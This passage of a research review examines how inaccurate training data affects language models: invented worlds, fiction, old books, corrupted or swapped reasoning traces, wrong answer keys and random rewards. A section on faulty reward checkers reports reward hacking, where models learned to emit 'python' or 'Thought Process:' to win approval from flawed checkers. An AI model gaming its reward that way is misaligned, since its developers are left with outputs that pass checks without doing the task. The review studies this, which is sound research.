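In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used text that makes claims, but only about invented people. A program called PhantomWiki creates a world of 25 people with relatives, friends and hobbies, and writes an encyclopedia-style article about each person. It also generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" and works out the answers by logic. Answering the hardest questions takes nine steps from article to article.

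The researchers used 10,000 of these questions, from 31 worlds, for reinforcement learning. Every prompt included all 25 articles, so the model could look up each fact it needed. The reward depended only on how well its final answer matched the program's answer. They then tested the model on real multi-hop questions and supplied the relevant paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones.

The scores of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, rose by 56 to 131 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Its F1 scores started low, at 0.36 out of 1 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue, and a score of 0.14 would still be poor after more than doubling. But the improvement is large for training that contained no real facts.

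Some of the gain might have come from learning how to present an answer, so Kabra and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for the correct format. This barely changed Qwen3-0.6B's scores, which makes the result for that model much more convincing. But it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's HotpotQA score from 0.02 to 0.43, so a good part of that model's apparent gain in reasoning came from learning the format.

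Two further checks support the same conclusion. The models improved on new invented worlds, including on questions that needed more steps than any they were trained on. On real questions with known intermediate answers, those answers appeared more often in the reasoning traces as training went on, although the reward was never based on the traces.

The researchers repeated the experiment with arithmetic word problems, questions about invented family trees, and puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. Each kind of data helped the smaller models on the real questions. The puzzles about liars deliberately include false statements, and the model has to work out which ones they are.

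Everything in a PhantomWiki article is invented, but the answer to every question is correct for the world the articles describe. If the program had given the wrong nephew as an answer, the model would have been rewarded for misreading the articles. The experiment therefore supports using invented premises, but not wrong answers. Errors in the steps of a worked solution are a separate issue.

The method also kept the model from learning the inventions as facts. Reinforcement learning trains the model only on what it writes itself, so it was never trained to predict the articles in the prompt. Facts about the people in one world were also useless in the next. FictionalQA, by contrast, used invented news reports in ordinary next-token training, and models learned to answer questions about the events. The same fictional sentences may be much safer in a prompt than in a pretraining corpus.

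Kabra and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. For this they used the arithmetic word problems, which come with worked solutions, and not the invented people. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen3:

| Training | 0.6B: word problems correct | 0.6B: HotpotQA F1 | 1.7B: word problems correct | 1.7B: HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.36 | 14% | 0.59 |
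| Supervised | 77% | 0.40 | 77% | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement | 65% | 0.48 | 85% | 0.67 |

The models learned the word problems well from supervised training but improved little on the real questions. The researchers conclude that supervised training failed to teach the general skill. That is slightly too strong for the smaller model, which gained 0.04 from supervised training and three times as much from reinforcement learning. A plausible explanation is that supervised training pushes a model to copy the generator's stock phrases along with its arithmetic, while reinforcement learning lets it keep its own way of writing. So whether a skill carries over from artificial text depends on the training method as well as the text.

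With the same number of examples, reinforcement learning on real questions still beat training on PhantomWiki, and it worked best when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. The invented worlds also helped less consistently in models with four and seven billion weights, although the researchers had to use poorer training settings for those because of limited computer memory. All the models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so the invented worlds improved a skill that was probably there in some form, which is a weaker result than teaching it from nothing.

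### Stories and novels

Language models have learned from fiction since at least 2018, when OpenAI trained its first GPT model on about 7,000 novels. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li created TinyStories, a set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words a small child would know. Models with fewer than ten million weights, trained only on these stories, could write several paragraphs of consistent and almost entirely grammatical English. At the time, models more than ten times as large often became incoherent after a few sentences.

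TinyStories shows that a model can learn grammar and basic coherence from events that never happened. It is weaker evidence about fiction in particular, because the small vocabulary and simple plots were probably the main reason the training worked, and equally simple true stories might have worked as well. Shinnick and colleagues used TinyStories instead of web pages in some tests, and their stack warm-up sped up the later learning of long chains with either kind of text.

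To find out what novels add to factual text, Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two versions of BERT, an older Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. One version learned from two billion words of Wikipedia. The other learned from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. The researchers then hid words in texts that neither model had seen:

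| Test text | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% correct | 63% correct |
| Novels | 54% correct | 66% correct |

Replacing a quarter of the encyclopedia with novels therefore lowered the score on the encyclopedia by two percentage points and raised the score on novels by twelve. The fiction may not have caused the two-point drop, since the second model was also trained on half a billion fewer words of Wikipedia.

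Roland and So, who are literary scholars, found that even in Wikipedia articles, the model trained on novels was better at predicting a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "could", "would", "know" and "want", but worse at predicting proper names such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie". They connect this with the way novels follow people and their thoughts, often over long stretches of dialogue. Predicting a pronoun is mostly a matter of pattern, because it depends on who is already in the text, while predicting a name in an encyclopedia more often requires outside knowledge.

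The two models also wrote different kinds of sentences on their own. About half of the sentences from the model trained on novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. The Wikipedia model wrote like an encyclopedia, but not always accurately. One of its sentences dates elections for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, to 1902, half a century before that house existed. So a model trained on largely accurate text can learn to sound factual and still make things up.

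This comparison supports a modest version of the source view. The model trained with novels did not start predicting romance-novel text in encyclopedia articles, or its score on them would have dropped much further. But the test counted all words equally, not just those that state facts about the world, so it could easily have missed a few false claims learned from novels.

A Norwegian experiment is larger and less favourable to fiction. The country's government wanted to know how much copyrighted books and newspapers contribute to language models, so that it could consider paying the authors. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, took a model with seven billion weights and continued its pretraining separately on different parts of the National Library of Norway's collections. They tested the results on 28 tasks, covering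 areas such as reading comprehension, world knowledge, translation and summarising. These were the average changes from the starting model:

| Added text | Size in words | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |

Fiction was the only addition that lowered the average score. It also made the model's writing more varied, and variety counted toward that average, so the scores for the other skills must have fallen slightly more than the average did.

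Factors other than truthfulness could explain the ranking in the table. Every model had the same number of extra training steps, and the fiction collection was the smallest, so the fiction model must have repeated its texts more often than the others did. Newspapers also suit tasks such as summarising articles and answering factual questions. A novel takes up as much training time as a stack of newspapers but contains far fewer of the facts that these tests cover, so the fiction model could do worse without learning any false facts.

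The difference also depends on what a model has already been trained on. In another comparison, De la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model pretrained mainly on English, and found that adding the whole collection of copyrighted books and newspapers made very little difference. They also suggest testing the effect of fiction separately, for instance on creative writing and understanding plots. Until someone runs those tests, a fall of 1.40 per cent in one training run is weak evidence against fiction, though it is somewhat better evidence that a developer who wants good scores on factual tasks should spend a limited budget on newspapers first.

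### Books from before 1913 and 1930

Old books are the hardest case to classify. Most of their authors were trying to tell the truth, and much of what they wrote is still correct. But the books also contain abandoned science and countries that no longer exist, and nothing about later events. A model trained only on old books has to learn its skills from an outdated picture of the world.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of this text comes from books in Harvard's library. The paper compares TypewriterLM with other historical models, including Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

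The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these two models and for two trained on modern text. ARC-Easy contains school science questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The researchers removed HellaSwag scenes that needed modern knowledge and had another language model rewrite some of the rest in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

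| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag, timeless scenes | HellaSwag, old-fashioned prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (to 1913) | 43.3 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie (to 1930) | 55.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 50.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 77.4 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Talkie did better than GPT-2 XL on school science, though its training data included nothing from the past ninety years. This shows that outdated text can support a fair amount of general ability, but Talkie has over eight times as many weights as GPT-2 XL, so its higher score isn't evidence that old books are better training data. Qwen3-4B was far ahead of both historical models on the first two tests.

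Much of that lead on HellaSwag disappeared in the last column. Removing modern topics had hardly changed any model's score, but changing the style lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about twelve points and raised TypewriterLM's by about four. Talkie and Qwen3-4B scored nearly the same on old-fashioned prose. So part of what looks like poor reasoning in a historical model is unfamiliarity with modern English, just as a modern model does worse partly because it is unfamiliar with older English.

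In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested historical models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. For each question, they checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than alternatives with wrong facts or the wrong style for the period. On questions of knowledge and inference, many of them from old reference books and textbooks, Talkie scored 44.0 per cent. A sister model, also with 13 billion weights but trained on web text, scored 34.1 per cent, and a modern Qwen model with 72 billion weights scored 38.0 per cent.

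A text that is outdated in 2026 was often accurate in 1900, and it seems to be better training material for questions about 1900. But when the models had to write their own answers, those trained on historical text could not match commercial models trained on far more text.

### What the historical models get wrong

Luo and colleagues also asked the models about 1,744 historical events. They counted an answer as fully correct if it gave the right year and some accurate information not already in the question. For events before each model's cutoff, the better of two fine-tuned versions of TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent for Talkie's fine-tuned version. Both scored close to zero on later events, as they should.

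TypewriterLM learned to write fluent period English from a library that covered two centuries of history, but it could not date most of the major events in that history. This matches the results with artificial languages in *Facts in Stats*, where a model learned where a fact belonged before it learned the fact itself. Many of TypewriterLM's mistakes therefore have nothing to do with false statements in its training text.

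Some of its definitions illustrate the same point. TypewriterLM defined "wheel" as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive". It described coaches as having two wheels and two horses, and defined "matches" as the act of matching things, with no mention of fire. People in 1913 knew what wheels and matches were. Railways may have been so prominent in the books that they shaped its definition of "wheel", but that would be a mistake about how words are used, and fact-checking the books would not have removed it.

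Results also depend on how the model is tested. The version of Talkie without fine-tuning got only 2.9 per cent of the event questions fully right, so it could not express most of its knowledge until it had learned to answer questions. But in the tests by Underwood and colleagues, which used probabilities, fine-tuning reduced Talkie's score on knowledge and inference from 44.0 to 25.1 per cent. Talkie's fine-tuning also relied on feedback from a modern AI model, which can introduce present-day ways of thinking. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this with TypewriterLM by restricting the example answers to words from the historical source passage plus a short list of function words.

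The most direct evidence that a model's facts depend on its sources comes from Classical Chinese. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with 983 million weights on books selected as written before 1840, then tested how well it and a modern model predicted chronicles of Chinese history written later. Its prediction error, relative to the modern model's, was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. In smaller models that shared the same design, adding court records from later decades cut this gap by about half, and the improvement began with events in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

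The model could still apply what it had learned about the language to things absent from its training text. When Liu gave it "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century word for a train, it continued with "so named because it has the force of fire". That is a sensible reading of the word for someone who has never seen a railway. An earlier version, whose corpus mistakenly included later books, correctly identified the carriage as a train.

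### Corpus size, scanning errors and misdated books

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of outdated content, most clearly because the models trained on such different amounts of text. TypewriterLM trained on its 54 billion tokens about two and a half times, for a total of 140 billion, while Qwen 3 trained on more than 250 times that total. A model trained on so little modern text would also do badly. Talkie's sister model is the right kind of control for this. Comparing it with Talkie on ordinary reasoning tests, with questions in both old and modern prose, would reveal more about the effect of outdated facts than any comparison with Qwen.

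The old texts also contain scanning errors. The software that converts page images to text misreads some letters, splits words at the ends of lines and mixes in library stamps. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with high scores for scanning quality and repaired some of the split words, but they did not measure how much harm the remaining errors did. Unlike a false date, these errors disrupt spelling and grammar, which a model is supposed to be able to learn from untrue text, so they could make old books look less useful for training than they are.

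Liu's Chinese corpus had a similar problem, but the cause was software that converted simplified characters into traditional ones and often chose the wrong character. One common word for "says" appeared as the character for "cloud" some 14,000 times after the names of classic texts. Twentieth-century editors had also added modern punctuation. Liu had to adjust the spelling and punctuation of the test texts before comparing models, so that they would not lose points for conventions unrelated to history.

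Finally, a corpus may contain text newer than its stated date. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty, because the program matched his surname to the dynasty's name. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after the model's supposed cutoff. The fact probably came from a series of reports on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The library's records gave later volumes the date of the first.

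## Worked solutions that contain errors

Kabra and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were correct within an invented world. A worked solution can also contain an error that would be wrong in any invented world, such as 94 × 32 = 163. Whether a model can learn to reason from such solutions depends a lot on the kind of error. An example problem is "A school has 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 50 pencils. How many are left?"

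| Version | Solution |
|---|---|
| Correct | 14 × 12 = 168. Let me check: 140 + 28 = 168, so that's right. Then 168 − 50 = 118. The answer is 118. |
| Corrupted digits | 94 × 32 = 163. Let me check: 740 + 21 = 508, so that's right. Then 968 − 57 = 412. The answer is 615. |
| Shuffled steps | Then 168 − 50 = 118. Let me check: 140 + 28 = 168, so that's right. 14 × 12 = 168. The answer is 118. |

The version with corrupted digits has half of its digits replaced at random. All of its equations are false, but its steps are still to multiply, check the product and subtract. The version with shuffled steps contains only true equations, but it subtracts from 168 before calculating 168. A fact-checker would remove the version with corrupted digits and keep the one with shuffled steps.

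### Wrong numbers and broken order

Li and colleagues, who argue that structure matters more than content, did this kind of damage to 4,618 correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on each damaged set and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. They also trained it on the same number of solutions with wrong final answers.

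| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits corrupted | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits corrupted | 62.0% |
| All digits corrupted | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, and corrupting 70 per cent of the digits lowered it by 4.3. Shuffling every step lowered it by 10.2, which removed the whole benefit of training. Replacing steps with ones from other problems lowered it even more, although the replacements all came from correct solutions. The models still copied the surface of good reasoning. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92 per cent of its responses with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there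 was nothing yet to reconsider.

The losses from wrong content look small partly because the full gain from training was only 9.6 points. Wrong final answers removed 3.2 points, a third of that gain, and corrupting 70 per cent of the digits removed nearly half. But some of the loss may be chance. About 2.5 of the 3.2 points came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, on which the model got three fewer right. In another test, removing 20 per cent of words like "wait" seemed to hurt more than removing 50 per cent, which is hard to explain except as noise. The damage from disordered steps is more reliable evidence, because it was much larger and grew steadily with the amount of shuffling.

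The collapse between 70 and 100 per cent corruption probably happens because the right digit stops being the most common one. A random replacement digit matches the original one time in ten, so at 70 per cent corruption the right digit still appears 37 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for each wrong digit. At full corruption, all ten digits are equally common. The model could also already do arithmetic, since it started at 84.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

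### Wrong solutions from a model, correct ones from people

A solution with a wrong final answer may be right in nearly every step. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared such solutions with correct ones written by people. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a fairly large model, write many solutions to each training problem, and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one kind at a time. These are the best scores that the smallest Gemma model, with two billion weights, reached during training:

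| Test | Correct, human-written | Wrong answer, model-written | Right answer, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | none available | 16% | 36% |

Training on the wrong solutions led to higher scores than training on the human ones on all three tests where both existed, and on GSM8K it did slightly better than training on the model's right ones. The human solutions were a weak baseline, though. On MATH-500, fine-tuning on them gave no improvement over the 17 per cent the model scored before fine-tuning, when its prompt included four worked examples. The GSM8K comparison also used only 594 training examples of each kind.

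Chandra and colleagues give two reasons for the result. One is that text from a related model is closer to what the small model would write itself. The small model's average loss at the start of training was about 0.58 on the model-written solutions and 0.86 on the human ones. To test this explanation, they had the large model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Training on the paraphrases raised the small model's MATH-500 score from 17 to 20 per cent, and a nine-billion-weight model's from 30 to 37, the larger model's best result with any training set. Wording clearly matters, but the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the small model than the originals, and they may also have been clearer or more complete.

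Their other reason is that wrong solutions contain many valid steps. They read ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers and judged that six had only minor problems. They also read ten with right answers and judged that four were fundamentally flawed. Twenty solutions are too few for a reliable percentage, but Ye and colleagues also found flawed reasoning behind many correct answers in a much larger sample.

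A further experiment sets a limit on how far style can make up for bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues asked the large model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer solutions:

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The flawed solutions were just as predictable to the small model as the good ones, but the model's accuracy still fell with each increase in the share of flawed solutions. When all the solutions were flawed, its accuracy was below the 12 per cent it scored before any training. The Countdown results were similar, because a single arithmetic error there misses the target, and wrong solutions were less than half as useful as right ones. Both results support the view that accuracy in training data matters, but they concern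 the validity of steps, not facts.

### Solutions borrowed from another problem

Researchers can also attach a valid solution to the wrong problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with 30-by-30-cell mazes. They ran A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and recorded each cell as the algorithm explored it. This record served as the reasoning trace, and the path through the maze served as the answer. They then made a second training set in which every maze kept its correct path but had the trace of a different maze. They trained each model, which had about 380 million weights, from scratch on 500,000 mazes.

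| Training text | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Another maze's trace and correct path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces produced only invalid traces, yet they solved more mazes than the models trained on correct traces, and far more than the model trained without traces. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the path, the swapped-trace model solved 99.5 per cent of mazes without loops, and its traces were still invalid. The same training raised the share of random-wall mazes that the correct-trace model solved from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of those solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

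When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100 per cent. They conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than meaningful, which fits the consistency view. If all the traces are irrelevant, a model can learn to ignore their content, but if half are relevant, it can't reliably distinguish them from the rest.

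A September 2026 experiment with arithmetic had less favorable results for swapped traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a program that generates school word problems about things like the number of organs per manatee in a salt marsh. iGSM records which quantities each answer depends on, so another program can check a trace line by line. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million weights each, from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

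| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82 per cent of familiar problems correctly but never wrote a valid trace. The model that wrote no trace scored higher, at 88 per cent, so the swapped traces at best made no difference, and the 82 per cent is not good evidence that a model can learn to reason from irrelevant solutions. Most of the swapped-trace model's success also came from short problems. It solved nearly all of those with up to four operations, but only 30 per cent of those with eleven. Beyond 15 operations it scored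 16 to 17 per cent, while always answering zero would score about 15.

The model had probably learned to do a few steps of arithmetic internally, without using the trace. That may well count as reasoning, and Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace does not rule it out. But it is not a general procedure, since the model did not cope with longer problems. Models gained this ability only from traces related to the problem at hand, though the traces did not have to be readable. The model trained on lightly scrambled traces matched the one trained on valid traces at every length, although none of its own traces passed the checker. Heavier scrambling hurt performance most on the long problems.

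The model trained on valid traces also produced invalid ones on unfamiliar problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6 per cent of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 0.5 per cent on problems with 15.

Compared with no trace, an irrelevant trace raised accuracy from 10 to 83 per cent in the mazes but lowered it from 88 to 82 per cent in the word problems. A long trace may give a network extra computation before it answers, whatever the trace contains, and this may help more with mazes than with short sums. The experiments also tested difficulty in different ways. Valmeekam and colleagues used new maze layouts on a grid of the same size, while Puduppully and colleagues made the calculation itself longer. The maze results therefore do not show that swapped traces can teach a method that extends to longer problems.

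### Filtering solutions by their answers

Developers who collect solutions from a strong model usually discard those with wrong answers. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand experiments on training data for reasoning, including a test of whether this filtering is worth doing. They generated 63,200 solutions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 that passed a filter. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on 31,600 solutions chosen at random and, in another run, on all 63,200.

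For mathematics data, training on the random selection of solutions gave an average score of 41.6 across eight tests of mathematics, code and science. Training only on solutions that a GPT model had judged correct gave 40.0, and training on all the solutions gave 41.9, though with twice as much data. Some filters did slightly better for code and science, but none clearly beat using all the solutions, so Guha and colleagues did not filter answers in their final recipe. They trained OpenThinker3-7B on 1.2 million unfiltered solutions, and it outperformed every other model of its size trained on public data at the time.

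This is good practical evidence against using an answer filter, but weaker evidence that training tolerates errors. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so most of them were probably right before any filtering. A filter can also remove useful problems, because the hardest ones get the most wrong answers. In the same experiments, choosing harder questions or ones with longer answers was among the most useful steps. If filtering by answer mostly removed hard problems, that loss could have cancelled out any benefit from greater accuracy.

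Guha and colleagues also found that the most accurate model was not the best teacher. QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, by 23 points on one, but its mathematics solutions raised the student's average from 41.6 to 44.2. QwQ and the student were both Qwen models, so familiar wording may have helped, but Guha and colleagues did not test that explanation.

All of these are scores on reasoning tests. They would not reveal whether wrong answers also change a model's conduct in other settings.

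### Rewards for wrong answers

In reinforcement learning the answer key decides which of the model's own attempts earn a reward, so one would expect a wrong key to be ruinous. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind DeepSeekMath-V2, found that for one popular model it barely seemed to matter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, and they trained it with several kinds of reward:

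| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from it. Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out something the model could already do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, its answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and those without code 28.0 per cent. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 per cent, even when the rewards were wrong or random.

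The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, proposes that false rewards can improve a model because the training algorithm clips its updates, limiting how far one step can change the probability of a token. This limit can favour whatever the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random. If that is right, it also explains why Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse with the same false rewards.

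Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a more deflating explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated problems. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark from May 2025, too recent for Qwen to have memorised, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

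They then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the reinforcement learning. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Rewarding only incorrect answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. They found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adjusting to the test's chat format. Before the reinforcement learning, the model scored far better when they left that format out.

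The evidence for memorisation is strong, but it does not exclude the explanation based on code, since a model could both recall answers and prefer code. The data from Shao and colleagues is at least compatible with memorisation. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is needed, because its own training sets are not among Qwen's listed sources, but this leaves open whether the test problems are. The revised *Spurious Rewards* itself warns that large gains on Qwen may not reflect real improvement in ability.

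### What truly wrong answer keys do

Some of the answer keys treated as wrong in the original experiment were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked these keys with GPT-5 models and by hand, and removed 16.4 per cent of them. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Li and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues also used automatic checks to collect wrong solutions, so some of those solutions may have been correct.

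Trained with the remaining 12,769 wrong answer keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, starting at about 1.5 points when 10 per cent were wrong. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as answer keys, the model became less accurate than it was before training.

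The wrong keys were mistakes the model itself often made, so it could match them easily. During training, it received about two and a half times as much reward from these keys as from correct ones. This reinforced its existing errors and did little to push it toward better answers.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of training on mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases with answers in the query language SQL, and found errors in 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion weights, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is probably the most useful result for a developer, because the errors were real and the models were large.

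### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

In other experiments, models tolerated a lot of noise in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and argues that the kind of error the checker makes explains most of the disagreement among them.

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

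J = 1 − a − b.

If the errors are random, training should still improve the model as long as J is above zero, only more slowly. Flipping 40 per cent of rewards gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. At 50 per cent, J is zero and the model learned nothing. J does not fully predict the outcome, however, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is still 0.4.

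A wrong answer key is worse than this kind of noise because it rewards the same mistake every time. An error that the model can trigger on any question is worse still. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. When the faulty rule worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it tended to approve responses that opened like careful reasoning. Soon, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

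Gupta and Joshi also report that rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 per cent were correct, often written in an unexpected notation or language. Software tests tend to err by passing faulty programs. A developer with a limited budget would do better to look for wrong answers that the checker consistently accepts than to count its errors, because a model can learn to produce such answers.

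## Whether facts and skills come from different documents and different weights

If a model learned facts from one set of documents and skills from another, a developer could fact-check the encyclopedias without having to check the algebra forums. If the model also stored facts in separate weights, a developer could remove or replace them after training without harming the skills. The structure view depends on at least one of these separations, and researchers have looked for both.

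### Which documents an answer depends on

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered to an answer is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. For a training document z and an answer q, the estimate is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

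L is the loss. ∇L(z) lists how the loss on the document changes with each weight, which determines how training on the document changes the weights, and ∇L(q) is the same list for the answer. When the two lists agree, training on the document also makes the answer more probable, and the influence is positive. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move. Including its inverse makes changes to the weights count for less in directions where that loss rises sharply. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it in a large model.

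Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of the company Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens from the pretraining text and ranked them all by influence on each of 80 questions per model. Forty questions were factual, such as how tall the tallest mountain in the world is. The other forty needed a calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential passages for each question, the top 0.01 per cent, for its answer:

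| Model | Factual questions with answer found | Reasoning questions with answer found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

A search of part of the sample found passages containing the result of an intermediate step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those passages did not rank near the top.

The passages that ranked highly for reasoning questions often demonstrated the method on other numbers. For the slope questions, one was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Code or formulas for the slope appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Passages that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, as in most of the other reasoning tasks. Different factual questions mostly depended on different passages. When Ruis and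 colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the reasoning ones but needed no reasoning, the overlap mostly disappeared. Some of the overlap in the reasoning tasks came from the way the steps were laid out.

This fits the idea that a false date harms one answer and a wrong number in an exercise harms almost nothing. A wrong formula could do more harm. In the larger model, only eight different passages supplied the slope method across all 20 questions, so a wrong formula in those could affect every slope the model calculates. But each passage had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual one, so one bad formula among many good ones might not matter much.

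The study covers three simple mathematical tasks, chosen because the models could already do them. The calculation includes only the MLP layers and treats attention as fixed, though attention may be important for reasoning. It also leaves out fine-tuning and most of the pretraining text. The models might have relied on rare passages that the sample missed, although Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. They measured which passages mattered but did not test what would happen if those passages were wrong.

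### Removing the sentences and retraining

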